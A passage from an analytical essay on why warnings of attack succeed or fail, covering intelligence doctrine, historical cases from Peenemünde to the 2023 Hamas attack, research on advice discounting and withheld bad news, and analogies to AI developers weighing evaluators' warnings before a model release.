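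She advises establishing the capability first and then inferring the intention from it. States seldom pay for a large build-up of forces that they do not expect to use, so an exceptional build-up is often the best sign of intent. Ignoring capability can be disastrous, as it was in November 1950, when US and allied forces in Korea kept advancing without preparing defences against a Chinese offensive because their leaders presumed that China did not intend to intervene.

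This inference is strong because a military build-up is expensive and deliberate. It is weaker for an AI model, which may become good at finding software flaws as a by-product of training to write code. The skill is therefore weak evidence of what the developer or the users plan to do with it. Grabo's advice on presentation applies better to AI. She found that policymakers had more than once failed to appreciate that an attack was likely, partly because nobody had explained in plain language how great the capability was.

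### Warning of new technology

Warning of an attack usually starts with a known adversary whose habits analysts can study. But nobody may yet know who will use a new technology or for what. The National Research Council's *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), which a committee wrote for the Defense Intelligence Agency, therefore starts from the capabilities that the United States most needs to keep.

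| Step | What the analysts do |
|---|---|
| Foundation | Take the US military's own strategy as the starting point |
| Focus | Ask which US capabilities, if threatened, would affect its military lead |
| Identify | Look for technologies that an adversary could use against them, and for visible signs of adoption |
| Assess | Judge how accessible the technology is, how mature the threat is and how serious the effect would be |
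| Prioritise | Decide how much effort each technology deserves |
| Task | Give collectors specific requirements |

Accessibility has three levels, from products anyone can buy to technologies that require investments of millions or billions of dollars. Maturity has four grades, taken from the Defense Intelligence Agency. At "futures", analysts have identified a possible threat but have seen no sign of it. At "watch", they monitor publications for breakthroughs. At "warning", they have signs of a prototype. "Alert" means that an identified adversary has a working capability. A technology may skip grades.

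The committee preferred grades to predicted dates because it considered such predictions almost always inaccurate. But a grade does not estimate the time left, which anyone building a defence needs to know. If a defence takes two years to build and an adversary can turn a prototype into a weapon in one, a "warning" issued at the prototype stage comes a year too late.

The committee also objected to the habit of watching for rivals to catch up. US analysts had traditionally assumed that their country led the world in science and technology, so they could look for foreign laboratories repeating steps that American ones had already taken. Where another country leads, there may be no earlier steps to compare with. The National Research Council called for new indicators and expected many to come from trade fairs, commercial websites and the funding of small start-ups. Such signs are hard to interpret,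 because the same advance may be a threat or an ordinary commercial product.

A leading AI developer has a similar problem with its newest model, since no earlier model shows exactly what the new one will be able to do. But the developer can test the model directly, while an intelligence service can rarely test what a foreign laboratory has built.

The committee tried its framework on four areas of US capability, including air superiority, but left the last two steps to later studies. Members chose the technologies from their own experience and did not survey the field. The trial showed that experts could use the framework to sort technologies, but did not test whether it leads to earlier warning.

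### Must analysts persuade, or only inform?

Proctor studied how practitioners understand warning. He used grounded theory, a method in which a researcher builds a theory from the material instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. He labelled passages first in existing documents on warning and then in his expert consultations, and grouped the labels into themes. The two core themes were guarding against surprise and communicating for effect. He then derived seven principles, including that warning is meant to persuade decision-makers and prompt distinct decisions.

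He also concluded that services should phase out the terms "strategic" and "tactical" warning because they cause misunderstanding. He instead defined warning as a mission, a communication and a mindset, and divided the mission into four functions. Exploratory warning surveys the range of possible threats, transition warning follows particular threats closely, and dynamic warning supports decisions during a crisis. Explicit warning delivers the message to someone with the authority to act. Making delivery a separate function makes it harder to assume that a good analysis will reach the right person on its own.

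Grounded theory is a good way to find out what practitioners think warning involves, but it cannot show whether analysts who try to persuade get better results than those who only inform, because that requires comparing outcomes.

Grabo argues that analysts should persuade policymakers. She considers a warning to have failed if the policymaker is not convinced or does not act when action is needed, and she says analysts must repeat it often and loudly enough. She points out that busy officials may read only the first paragraph of a report. They may also be reassured to read that an adversary can attack "if he chooses", even when the analyst believes the choice has already been made. Copple gives analysts the narrower job of interpreting the information and presenting it clearly, leaving decision-makers to choose whether to act.

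Grabo is right that a warning can be accurate and still go unnoticed. But analysts who press for a particular response give their readers a reason to suspect exaggeration. Crawford and Sobel showed that this kind of suspicion limits what an adviser can credibly convey. Analysts can avoid much of this problem by insisting that readers respond to the warning but leaving the choice of response to them.

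### The wish for unambiguous warning

Some decision-makers want to wait for a warning that leaves no doubt. Copple attended a US military planning session where officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and ended with their views, if anything, further apart. She argues that many in the US defence establishment wrongly expect such a warning to arrive in time for final preparations.

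Before October 1973, Israel expected 48 hours of unambiguous warning, enough time to call up its reserves. Its analysts relied on an informal checklist called the Concept, according to which Egypt would not go to war without long-range air power and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counter-attack deep into its territory. The head of Israeli military intelligence therefore watched Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign. The analysts had assumed that any war would start this way, but Egypt had changed its plan and would send ground forces across the canal first. Two days before the attack, Egypt also released some reservists, which made its preparations look like another exercise. Israel ordered a partial call-up only on the morning of the attack.

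Near-certainty also requires a lot of evidence when attacks are rare. To raise the probability of an attack from 5 to 95 per cent, the signs' likelihood ratios must multiply to 361. The ratios for the three independent signs in the worked example multiply to only 24.

Copple recommends basing military plans on ambiguous warning and on the adversary's posture and readiness. Her two main cases, the 1973 war and Pearl Harbor, were disasters, so they cannot show how often her policy would have produced false alarms. The advice is easiest to follow when early measures cause little disruption and can be reversed. For example, a general can cancel leave, and an AI developer can restrict access to a model while running more tests.

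### Numerical probabilities

US intelligence analysts commonly describe their confidence as high, moderate or low, partly to avoid false precision. Copple notes that readers elsewhere in government often do not understand the difference between moderate and high. Confidence is also easy to confuse with probability. For example, an analyst with excellent sources may have high confidence that the chance of an attack is only 10 per cent.

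Expressing probabilities in words creates a similar problem. If a report calls an attack "a real possibility", one reader may take this to mean 10 per cent and another 40 per cent. If the bar for acting is 25 per cent, they would make opposite decisions, and they might not realise that they differed only over what the phrase meant. Giving a number prevents this. It also lets a service check its analysts' record. If an analyst gives 50 events a 20 per cent chance each, about ten of them should happen.

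In Bolton and Katok's experiment, probabilities worked better than recommendations, which offers some support for using numbers. But the experiment did not compare numbers with words such as "likely", and the probabilities in the game were correct, whereas an analyst's probability is a judgement. A report of 56 per cent would be badly misleading if the signs shared a cause, so analysts should state the assumption on which the number most depends. According to Grabo, trying to estimate probabilities also brings out facts and precedents that analysts might otherwise overlook.

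### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. The Agranat Commission, which investigated Israel's failure to anticipate the 1973 war, called for more diverse and dissenting views in intelligence analysis, and Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge accepted assessments. The unit did not prevent the surprise attack of 7 October 2023, but that one failure doesn't show how many other mistakes the unit may have corrected.

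If an appointed devil's advocate objects to every assessment, an objection is as likely when the assessment is right as when it is wrong. The objection itself therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is not evidence against the assessment, and colleagues are right to give it no weight. The advocate can still change their minds by presenting new evidence or pointing out an assumption they had missed.

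De Valk suggests using devil's advocates to challenge the choice of scenarios and indicators, since analysts who watch for the wrong signs can miss a threat. In 1973, a devil's advocate could have asked how Egypt might attack without controlling the air, and what preparations that would require.

Genuine dissenters may be more useful than appointed ones because they believe their objections. In Grabo's experience, the most accurate judgements in a crisis often came from a minority within each agency. Footnotes usually recorded dissent only when a whole agency disagreed, so they missed these minority views. Grabo may overrate such minorities, since people are more likely to remember one that correctly predicted an invasion than one that wrongly predicted one. A service can test her impression with little effort by recording dissenters' probabilities alongside the majority's and comparing both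 with what happens.

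## What do states' warnings about adversaries show?

Warnings about an adversary's capability have had very different outcomes. In 1943, British leaders acted on a warning about a German rocket and were right to do so. In the 1950s, American leaders believed a warning about a Soviet satellite but gave it little priority, then acted on a warning about Soviet missiles that proved wrong. In 2023, Israeli officers dismissed a warning about Hamas that proved right. Because these four cases were picked for their different outcomes, they cannot show how often each outcome occurs. They are more useful for testing scholars' explanations of why warnings fail, which are based mostly on disasters.

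### The German rocket, 1943

In November 1939 an anonymous German scientist sent the British embassy in Oslo a report on secret weapons, including work on rockets. British intelligence learned little more until March 1943, when it secretly recorded two captured German generals talking. One of them, who had visited a rocket testing ground, knew that their prison was near London and wondered why he had heard no explosions.

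The chiefs of staff warned Winston Churchill, the prime minister, in April, and Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, took charge of an investigation. Aircraft photographed Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic coast. In June R. V. Jones, the head of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, found what looked like a rocket in one of the photographs.

Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, did not believe it. British experts knew mainly solid-fuel rockets, and they calculated that one able to hit London with a large warhead would weigh 60 tons or more. Lindemann thought such a rocket absurd. He suspected the objects at Peenemünde were dummies, meant to draw attention away from something more practical, such as a pilotless aircraft.

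Churchill heard both sides at a meeting on 29 June. In his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978), Jones recalls asking why the Germans would stage a hoax that invited the British to bomb one of their most important research stations. Those present decided on a heavy raid. Bomber Command was busy attacking German cities and needed longer nights to reach the Baltic, so it waited until 17 August. Nearly 600 bombers took part and 40 did not return. The bombs killed several hundred foreign labourers in a nearby camp.

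The rocket was real and became known as the V-2. It used liquid fuel, weighed about 13 tons and carried a warhead of about one ton, whereas some British estimates had gone as high as ten tons. Lindemann was therefore wrong about its existence but right that a rocket as large as his colleagues described was implausible. He was also right about the pilotless aircraft, which the Germans were developing as the V-1. A common estimate is that the raid delayed the V-2 by about two months. The first one hit London in September 1944, and V-2s killed about 2,700 people in Britain.

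British leaders could act before settling the argument about the rocket, because Peenemünde was a real research station and bombing it would do some good even if Lindemann was right. His objections made the warning less likely to be correct, but not by enough to make the raid a bad decision.

### The Soviet satellite, 1955–57

In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an aide to the director of the CIA, advised that either superpower could almost certainly launch a small satellite within three years, and suggested that the United States go first. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, trace the warnings that followed through declassified papers. In December 1955 the US intelligence agencies agreed in a National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later the CIA's scientific analysts thought the Soviets could do it in late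 1956 or early 1957 if they spared no effort. A new estimate in March 1957 moved the date from 1958 to 1957.

Much of the evidence was public. Soviet scientists discussed their plans at conferences, and in 1956 some mentioned 12 to 14 satellites, about twice the American number. But when Leonid Sedov, the programme's lead scientist, said his country might not be ready in time, CIA staff could not tell whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to make the Americans relax. In April 1957 the agency found signs of preparations for a launch, but these could equally have been for a long-range missile test.

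Officials disagreed mainly over whether it mattered which country reached orbit first. CIA officials and Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to President Eisenhower, argued that the first country to do so would gain great prestige. The National Security Council said the same in a policy paper that Eisenhower approved in May 1955. But he did not want a satellite to slow the military missile programme or expose its technology, and he hoped that a peaceful scientific satellite would establish the right to fly over other countries in space, which would help American spy satellites later.

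The administration therefore chose a Navy project called Vanguard, which offered better instruments, over an Army proposal that used an existing rocket and could have been ready a year earlier. When the cost rose in 1956, Eisenhower continued the programme mainly because he had already announced it.

Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October 1957. The American public was shocked, and newspapers accused the CIA of missing it. The agency had repeatedly warned the president, but it had briefed only a few senior members of Congress.

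Eisenhower heeded the warning in the sense used here, because he received it, weighed it and had reasons for not racing. Some of those reasons were good. Photographs from U-2 spy planes showed him that the Soviet Union was not far ahead in missiles. But he underestimated the political effect of coming second, which his own advisers had explicitly warned him about.

Ryan and Keeley were writing in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an interest in clearing itself, but they also report evidence against it. A review after the launch found that the March 1957 estimate had rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts. In July 1957 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had told the Pentagon that there was too little evidence to give a probability for any launch date. Herbert Scoville, who ran scientific intelligence, said in 1961 that his analysts had guessed right but had not succeeded,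 because they lacked the facts to make readers act.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

Sputnik made Americans more willing to believe the worst about Soviet missiles. The rocket that launched it, the R-7, was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), so the Soviet Union could now in principle hit American cities. Intelligence analysts had good evidence that the R-7 could fly, but hardly any about how many the Soviet Union was building. Their forecasts, since declassified, rose and then fell.

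| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes at some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place (majority view) |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual operational launchers, September 1961 | 4, at the Plesetsk base |

U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights over it ended after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. Analysts therefore estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if the leadership wanted a large force quickly. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

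US Air Force intelligence gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and the Air Force stood to operate most of the new American missiles. By June 1961 the intelligence chiefs of the Army and Navy believed that the Soviet Union had only a few ICBMs. They were right, though they too had an interest in their estimate, because money for Air Force missiles might come out of their services' budgets.

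Eisenhower suspected that the warnings were exaggerated and refused the most expensive proposals, but he sped up missile programmes and offered to place medium-range missiles in allied countries. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he could find no gap, but the new administration still accelerated production and later settled on 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. The gap was one reason for this, but Kennedy also wanted missiles that could survive a first strike.

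Photographs from the first spy satellites largely ended the dispute in September 1961. By then the United States had several dozen ICBMs, so the gap was in its favour. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of R-7s while they waited for a better missile, because the R-7 took hours to prepare and needed an enormous launch site. The American build-up doesn't explain the low Soviet number.

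Like the missile forecast, the satellite forecast covered only what the Soviets could do. Ryan and Keeley quote a 1958 CIA review which pointed out that analysts had said the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957, without predicting that they would. This weakness escaped notice because the satellite forecast came true. Soviet leaders wanted to be first in space, but they did not want hundreds of R-7 missiles, so the missile forecast turned out wrong.

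The false alarm did harm beyond the money spent. Some of the medium-range missiles went to Turkey, where the Soviet Union resented them, and their removal became part of the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

### Hamas before 7 October 2023

Israeli military intelligence had a Hamas plan for a large attack eighteen months before Hamas carried one out. In *Bringing Politics Back In*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, Stein (2024) describes how Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, obtained the plan in April 2022. The plan called for Hamas to fire a barrage of rockets, use drones to knock out the cameras and automated guns on the border fence, and send gunmen across on paragliders and motorcycles. It gave no date, but intelligence officers understood that Hamas would attack on a Saturday or a Jewish holiday. Four senior officers, including the head of military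 intelligence, were briefed, and the plan was dismissed as beyond Hamas's means. It never reached the defence minister or the prime minister, although commanders claim to have sent it to both ministers' offices.

In 2023, women who watched the border for the Israeli army reported that Hamas was flying drones near the fence every day and practising attacks on a replica of an Israeli observation post. Shortly before Hamas attacked that October, a sergeant in Unit 8200 emailed senior intelligence officers that Hamas had rehearsed its attack plan and could carry it out on command. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, quote a lieutenant colonel's reply to the sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me."

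The officers had some reason for doubt. Hamas had stayed out of two recent rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, which suggested that Hamas wanted to avoid war. It had also never attacked on this scale, and Israel had spent more than a billion dollars on the fence. But in a 2016 simulation, a few dozen fighters had got through an earlier fence, and Stein reports that the army apparently never tested the new one. Hamas also worked to keep Israel confident. Its leaders staged telephone conversations for Israel to intercept, and its fighters approached the fence often so that observers would get used to seeing them.

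An apparent false alarm then made commanders more confident that Hamas was deterred. In late September, some officers in the south expected a limited raid over the Yom Kippur holiday and recommended striking first, according to Israeli press reports that the army denies. Commanders sent extra battalions to the border, and no attack came. But Hamas may have been waiting for the battalions to leave, which would make this a near miss and a reason for more concern.

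Late on 6 October, intelligence officers received signs that a Hamas commander was preparing a raid. Senior officers conferred by telephone at midnight and decided Hamas was probably holding an exercise. Early the next morning, Israeli intelligence detected that Hamas had switched on hundreds of mobile phones with Israeli SIM cards, and senior officers conferred again at about 3 am. They still thought Hamas was holding an exercise or, at worst, planning a small kidnapping, and sent a few special teams. They did not know that one of Unit 8200's technical systems had been down since 11 pm, so the lack of alerts from it may have reassured them.

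The army had directed its attention and troops to other threats. That morning it had 400 combat soldiers and a dozen tanks on the Gaza border, compared with four or five battalions facing Lebanon and 21 or 22 in the West Bank. Several thousand fighters crossed the border in more than 100 places, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostage.

### Signals, noise and inevitable failure

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of why warnings fail. She distinguished signals, which point to the coming attack, from noise, the much larger amount of irrelevant or misleading information. The signals are easy to pick out after the attack, but beforehand each one also has an innocent explanation.

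This fits the night before the Hamas attack, since Hamas had switched on Israeli SIM cards on earlier occasions without attacking. It also explains why the CIA could not name a date for Sputnik. But officers found the Hamas plan, read it and rejected it, so noise did not hide it. *Strategic Surprise* (2025), a debate published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, points out that later studies of other surprise attacks found reliable warnings that their readers had misinterpreted. One such attack was Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941.

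Richard Betts, a political scientist who worked on a US Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies, argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence is ambiguous, so analysts interpret it using what they already believe, and those beliefs will sometimes be wrong. Reforms bring their own problems. For example, if analysts warn more readily, they miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Betts also held that the most serious mistakes usually come from the leaders who use intelligence rather than the people who collect or analyse it.

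The missile gap illustrates his point about trade-offs. After Sputnik, analysts had good reason to avoid underestimating Soviet rockets again, and they overestimated them instead. The Vanguard decision fits his point about leaders, as does an example in Gomez's *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure* (2025). In 1990, US analysts correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break up violently, but the forecast had no apparent effect on US policy.

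In the INSS debate, the historian Azar Gat goes further. He counts about a dozen attempts by states in the twentieth century to open a war with a surprise attack, and finds that every one succeeded. However, his count leaves out attacks that a state called off because its target had prepared, which are the cases where warning would have worked best. Gat still sees some value in warning. Before the 1973 war, intelligence on Syria's build-up led Israel to increase its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, even though its analysts did not expect war. Gat believes Israel would otherwise have lost the Golan.

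Betts argues persuasively that some warnings must fail in the long run, but his argument helps less with individual cases. It doesn't explain why Churchill's government acted on an uncertain warning about a rocket while Israeli officers dismissed a detailed plan.

### Individual leaders

Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of intelligence, puts more weight on the people involved. In his work on the 1973 war, he assigns much of the blame to Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence.

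Israel had a secret means of listening to senior officials in Cairo, which was supposed to give definite warning of war. Stein recounts that it was right in May 1973, when King Hussein of Jordan and an Egyptian adviser who spied for Israel both warned that an Egyptian exercise was cover for an attack. The system indicated that it was not, and no attack came.

In October, Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan repeatedly questioned their intelligence chiefs. When they asked Zeira what the system had picked up, he replied that the lines were "absolutely quiet". He did not tell them that he had left it switched off apart from a brief test, and nobody has explained why. Meir later testified that knowing about the system had made her confident that war would not come without warning.

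Lindemann might have done similar damage in 1943, since Churchill trusted him more than any other scientist. But Churchill also heard directly from Jones and Sandys, and the main evidence was a set of photographs that others could examine. Meir and Dayan asked good questions but depended on one man for the answer. An executive who hears about test results only through one team's head is in much the same position.

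Personality is a weaker explanation of the Hamas case. Several commanders dismissed Hamas's attack plan in 2022, and a larger group agreed on a wrong reading of the last signs before the attack, so replacing any one person would probably have changed little.

### Dahl's comparison of failures and successes

Most of these explanations come from studies of failure, which cannot show whether the supposed cause was also present when warnings worked. Leaders who heed a warning, for example, may be just as biased towards their existing beliefs. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl therefore compared failures with successes.

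For conventional war, Dahl mainly compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. He then tested his conclusions on nine shorter cases, from the start of the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. For terrorism, he compared the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa with a plot against New York that the authorities stopped in 1993, then examined the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also collected failed plots against American targets. Dahl (2011) analysed 176 of them in *The Plots that Failed*, and his list later grew to 227, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Terrorism in America*.

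Dahl found that warnings succeed when precise intelligence about a particular attack reaches decision-makers who are willing to listen. A general warning that an enemy is hostile seldom leads to action, even when it is correct. Before the embassy bombings, officials already knew that the group responsible was hostile, but they had no specific warning that convinced them to act. Dahl therefore rejects the common view that the remedy is more imagination or better analysis of existing information.

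Midway met both of his conditions. By the spring of 1942, navy codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of Japan's naval code, and they concluded that Japan would attack the island in early June. Rivals in Washington disagreed. To check the target, the base at Midway sent an uncoded radio message that its water plant had broken down. The Japanese soon reported in a message of their own that the place they planned to attack was short of water.

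*The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020) records the argument for preparing for a Japanese attack on Midway. If the attack did not come on 3 June, the navy might look silly, but its ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If it came and the navy was not ready, the result would be another Pearl Harbor. The argument persuaded Admiral Chester Nimitz because a false alarm would have done so little harm. He accepted the codebreakers' view, recalled his carriers from the South Pacific and surprised the Japanese fleet.

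Dahl's comparison improves on studies that cover only disasters, but it has weaknesses. Herman Reinhold, reviewing the book for Air University Press, found the nine shorter cases thin and too focused on American analysts. Dahl considered why the United States failed to foresee the 1973 attack on Israel, but not how Israeli leaders responded to their own intelligence. In another review for Air University Press, Jamie Sculerati suggested that the military and terrorist cases differ in who receives the warning. Military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, whereas law enforcement officers want evidence that will stand up in court. The terrorist cases may therefore make precise warnings seem more necessary than they are for military commanders.

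Dahl acknowledges that some organisations studying terrorism prosecutions believe the government has exaggerated how many plots it foiled. If some of the listed plots were never serious, stopping them is weak evidence of how officials would handle a serious one.

Another difficulty is that leaders in the main successes Dahl cites had recently suffered an attack. Nimitz took command after Pearl Harbor, and the authorities in New York stopped the 1993 plot a few months after a bomb exploded at the World Trade Center. Britain was already at war when it bombed Peenemünde. Leaders may become receptive mainly because they have just seen the harm that ignoring a warning can do. If so, Dahl's second condition is hard to create before a disaster.

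Dahl also chose his cases from attacks and plots, not from warnings. To find out whether officials usually heed precise warnings, he would need a sample of precise warnings, including ones they ignored. The Hamas plan would belong in that sample because it was precise about the method of attack, though not about the date, and the officers who read it did nothing.

The missile gap shows that receptive leaders can also act on a warning that is wrong. More precise evidence would have helped, as the satellite photographs eventually did. But precise evidence often comes late, so Copple argues against basing military plans on it. Britain had time to bomb Peenemünde because the rocket was still more than a year from use. On the night of 6 October 2023, even a perfect warning would have left Israel only a few hours.

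### Political priorities

Stein argues that psychology and organisation explain how leaders protect their beliefs, but not which beliefs they protect. She argues that leaders protect the beliefs that suit their political priorities, questioning assessments that conflict with those priorities but not convenient ones.

Her evidence comes from Benjamin Netanyahu's government, which took office in December 2022. Two far-right parties in his coalition wanted above all to expand Israeli settlement in the West Bank. Ministers had no reason to challenge the army's assessment that Hamas was deterred, because it allowed them to concentrate on settlement. The government also wanted to weaken the Supreme Court. In March and July 2023 the head of research in military intelligence warned Netanyahu in writing that the resulting turmoil made Israel look weak and could encourage its enemies to attack. The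 head of Shin Bet, the domestic security service, told him in July that war was coming.

Netanyahu regarded these warnings as interference in politics and called them exaggerated. Stein reports that he also made it known that he expected any future warning of war to include detailed information. A leader who demands enough proof can reject almost any warning, and can discourage analysts from sending one at all, even if the demand sounds like Dahl's advice to obtain precise intelligence.

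Stein contrasts this with 1973, when Meir and Dayan pressed their intelligence chiefs. The comparison shows that leaders can behave differently, but not that questioning prevents surprise, since Israel was surprised both times. Stein argues that the questions might well have limited the damage if Zeira had answered truthfully. She concedes that the evidence on 2023 is not definitive, because Israel had not yet held an official inquiry.

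A more serious problem for her explanation is that officers dismissed the Hamas plan after obtaining it in April 2022, when Netanyahu was in opposition, and the belief that Hamas was deterred went back to the fighting of May 2021. The later government's priorities can explain why nobody reopened the question in 2023 and why so many troops were in the West Bank, but not the original mistake. Stein claims only that politics left the officers' assessment unchallenged, not that it caused the assessment. The warnings that reached Netanyahu were also mostly about Israel's apparent weakness and its enemies' intentions. The capability warning, that Hamas could carry out a large ground attack, had not got past lower levels. Hanauer and Connell accordingly blame civilian leaders for shifting attention and resources away from Gaza, and military and intelligence leaders for refusing to question their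 assumptions.

Her argument also fits the American cases. Eisenhower accepted the forecast that the Soviets would launch a satellite but gave little weight to its effect on prestige, which would have been a reason to change a programme he preferred. The missile gap suited the Air Force and Kennedy's candidacy, so neither Kennedy nor the Air Force had much reason to look for flaws in the figures. Priorities can therefore lead people to accept false warnings as well as reject sound ones.

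Researchers can match almost any decision to a political priority afterwards, so a fairer test would record what leaders want before a warning arrives and then check whether they demand more evidence for unwelcome assessments than for welcome ones. Researchers could study an AI developer the same way, by comparing how many repeat tests executives request when a result would delay a launch and when it would allow one.

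## Why do organisations pass over sound warnings?

Organisations can pass over a sound warning even when it threatens nobody's priorities. Psychologists have found that people give too little weight to advice and hesitate to pass on bad news, though most of the evidence comes from situations with little at stake. The best-documented case of engineers failing to stop a launch they had warned against is that of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in January 1986.

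### Giving advice too little weight

In the usual experiment on advice, people make an estimate, see an adviser's estimate, and may then revise their own. Psychologists measure how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion. For example, if someone dates an event to 1800, an adviser suggests 1850 and the person settles on 1815, they have given the advice a weight of 0.3. If the two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight is 0.5, because averaging cancels some of the errors. Participants in the study also formed opinions of advisers quickly, and how they revised those opinions suggests that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain.

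*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. How far they moved did not depend on their age, their gender or how individualist their culture was.

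Such discounting can change a release decision. Suppose an executive thinks a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing serious harm, an evaluator thinks the chance is 30 per cent, and the executive will delay release if their own estimate reaches 12.5 per cent. An executive who moves 37 per cent of the way towards the evaluator's estimate arrives at 12.4 per cent and releases the model, whereas moving 48 per cent of the way would raise the estimate to 15.4 per cent and delay the release.

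Even a weight of 48 per cent is too low for advice from someone who knows much more than the decision-maker. If the executive's typical error is twice the evaluator's, and neither is biased, the best weight for the evaluator's estimate is 80 per cent.

One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested whether people discount advice because they don't know how good the adviser is. Their 89 participants judged which way dots on a screen were moving and received advice from seven artificial advisers. In one of the two experiments, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's. Participants still gave their own judgement too much weight, which lost them the most accuracy when the adviser was better than they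 were. Telling an executive that an evaluator has an excellent record may therefore help less than it should.

*Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their initial opinion. Discounting a distant estimate is partly reasonable, since it is more likely to be wrong. But a warning is useful mainly when it is far from what the recipient expects. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018) found that people discounted advice less on difficult tasks, where they were less sure of themselves, and when the advice came from an expert.

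How a warning is presented also matters. In *Advice taking vs combining opinions*, Milyavsky and Gvili report six experiments with 3,411 people, who gave an estimate more weight when it was presented as advice than as an opinion. Evaluators who want decision-makers to treat a result as a warning should probably label it as a warning.

These experiments differ considerably from a launch meeting, where executives usually decide together and may have worked with the evaluator for years. Bailey and colleagues left out decisions made by pairs and groups, and the adviser was anonymous in most of the studies they combined.

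### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) studied whether people pass on bad news to the person it is meant for. In their laboratory, each participant took a telephone message asking another person, who had not yet arrived, to call home about either good or bad news. Participants were more likely to pass on the whole message when the news was good, and when it was bad they tended to say only that the person should call home. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to exclude other explanations, such as past dealings with the recipient or an obvious punishment for delivering the message. Researchers call this reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, short for keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages.

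People are also reluctant to pass on bad news when they never meet the recipient. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if lost. Finders returned more cards with good news than with bad, but only if the message was important, and not in Madrid. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a later experiment with 309 people, found that messengers were just as reluctant by text message or email as face to face. The messengers seemed more worried about distressing the recipient than about how they would look.

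Evaluators may feel less of this reluctance because their job is to report results, but the managers between them and the chief executive may feel more. Suppose four managers each pass on 95 per cent of good news but only 80 per cent of bad news. The chief executive will hear 81 per cent of the good news and 41 per cent of the bad. Each manager has distorted the picture only a little, but if half of all results are bad, only about a third of the results that reach the chief executive will be bad.

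### Silence at work

Employees may also say nothing. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted and seldom test. They first interviewed employees at a large corporation, who withheld even suggestions meant to help the company. They then surveyed people elsewhere to see whether the beliefs were common, and developed measures of five of them. These measures helped predict who stayed silent, even after accounting for other known causes of silence.

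| Belief | What it might lead an AI evaluator to do |
|---|---|
| The boss identifies with the current way of working and will take criticism personally | Leave a weak test plan alone because the boss designed it |
| You need solid data or a solution before you speak | Wait for another round of tests |
| You should not go over the boss's head | Drop the matter when the boss does not pass it on |
| You should not embarrass the boss in front of others | Say nothing at the launch meeting |
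| Speaking up will damage your career | Soften the report |

Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, attributes employees' beliefs about speaking up partly to their dealings with authority over time. If so, a chief executive who invites criticism may get little from people who learned to keep quiet under someone else. However, researchers cannot easily observe what people did not say, so the evidence depends heavily on employees' own accounts. Those accounts also do not show how many of the unspoken concerns were sound.

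### The night before Challenger

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary ring behind it. When a booster ignited, the pressure inside forced its joints slightly open, and the rings had to fill the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly.

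The Utah company Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. In January 1985, a shuttle launched with the O-rings that sealed its booster joints at 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, later found soot between the two rings of a joint, which meant hot gas had got past the primary ring. That July he warned his management in a memo that the problem could kill people.

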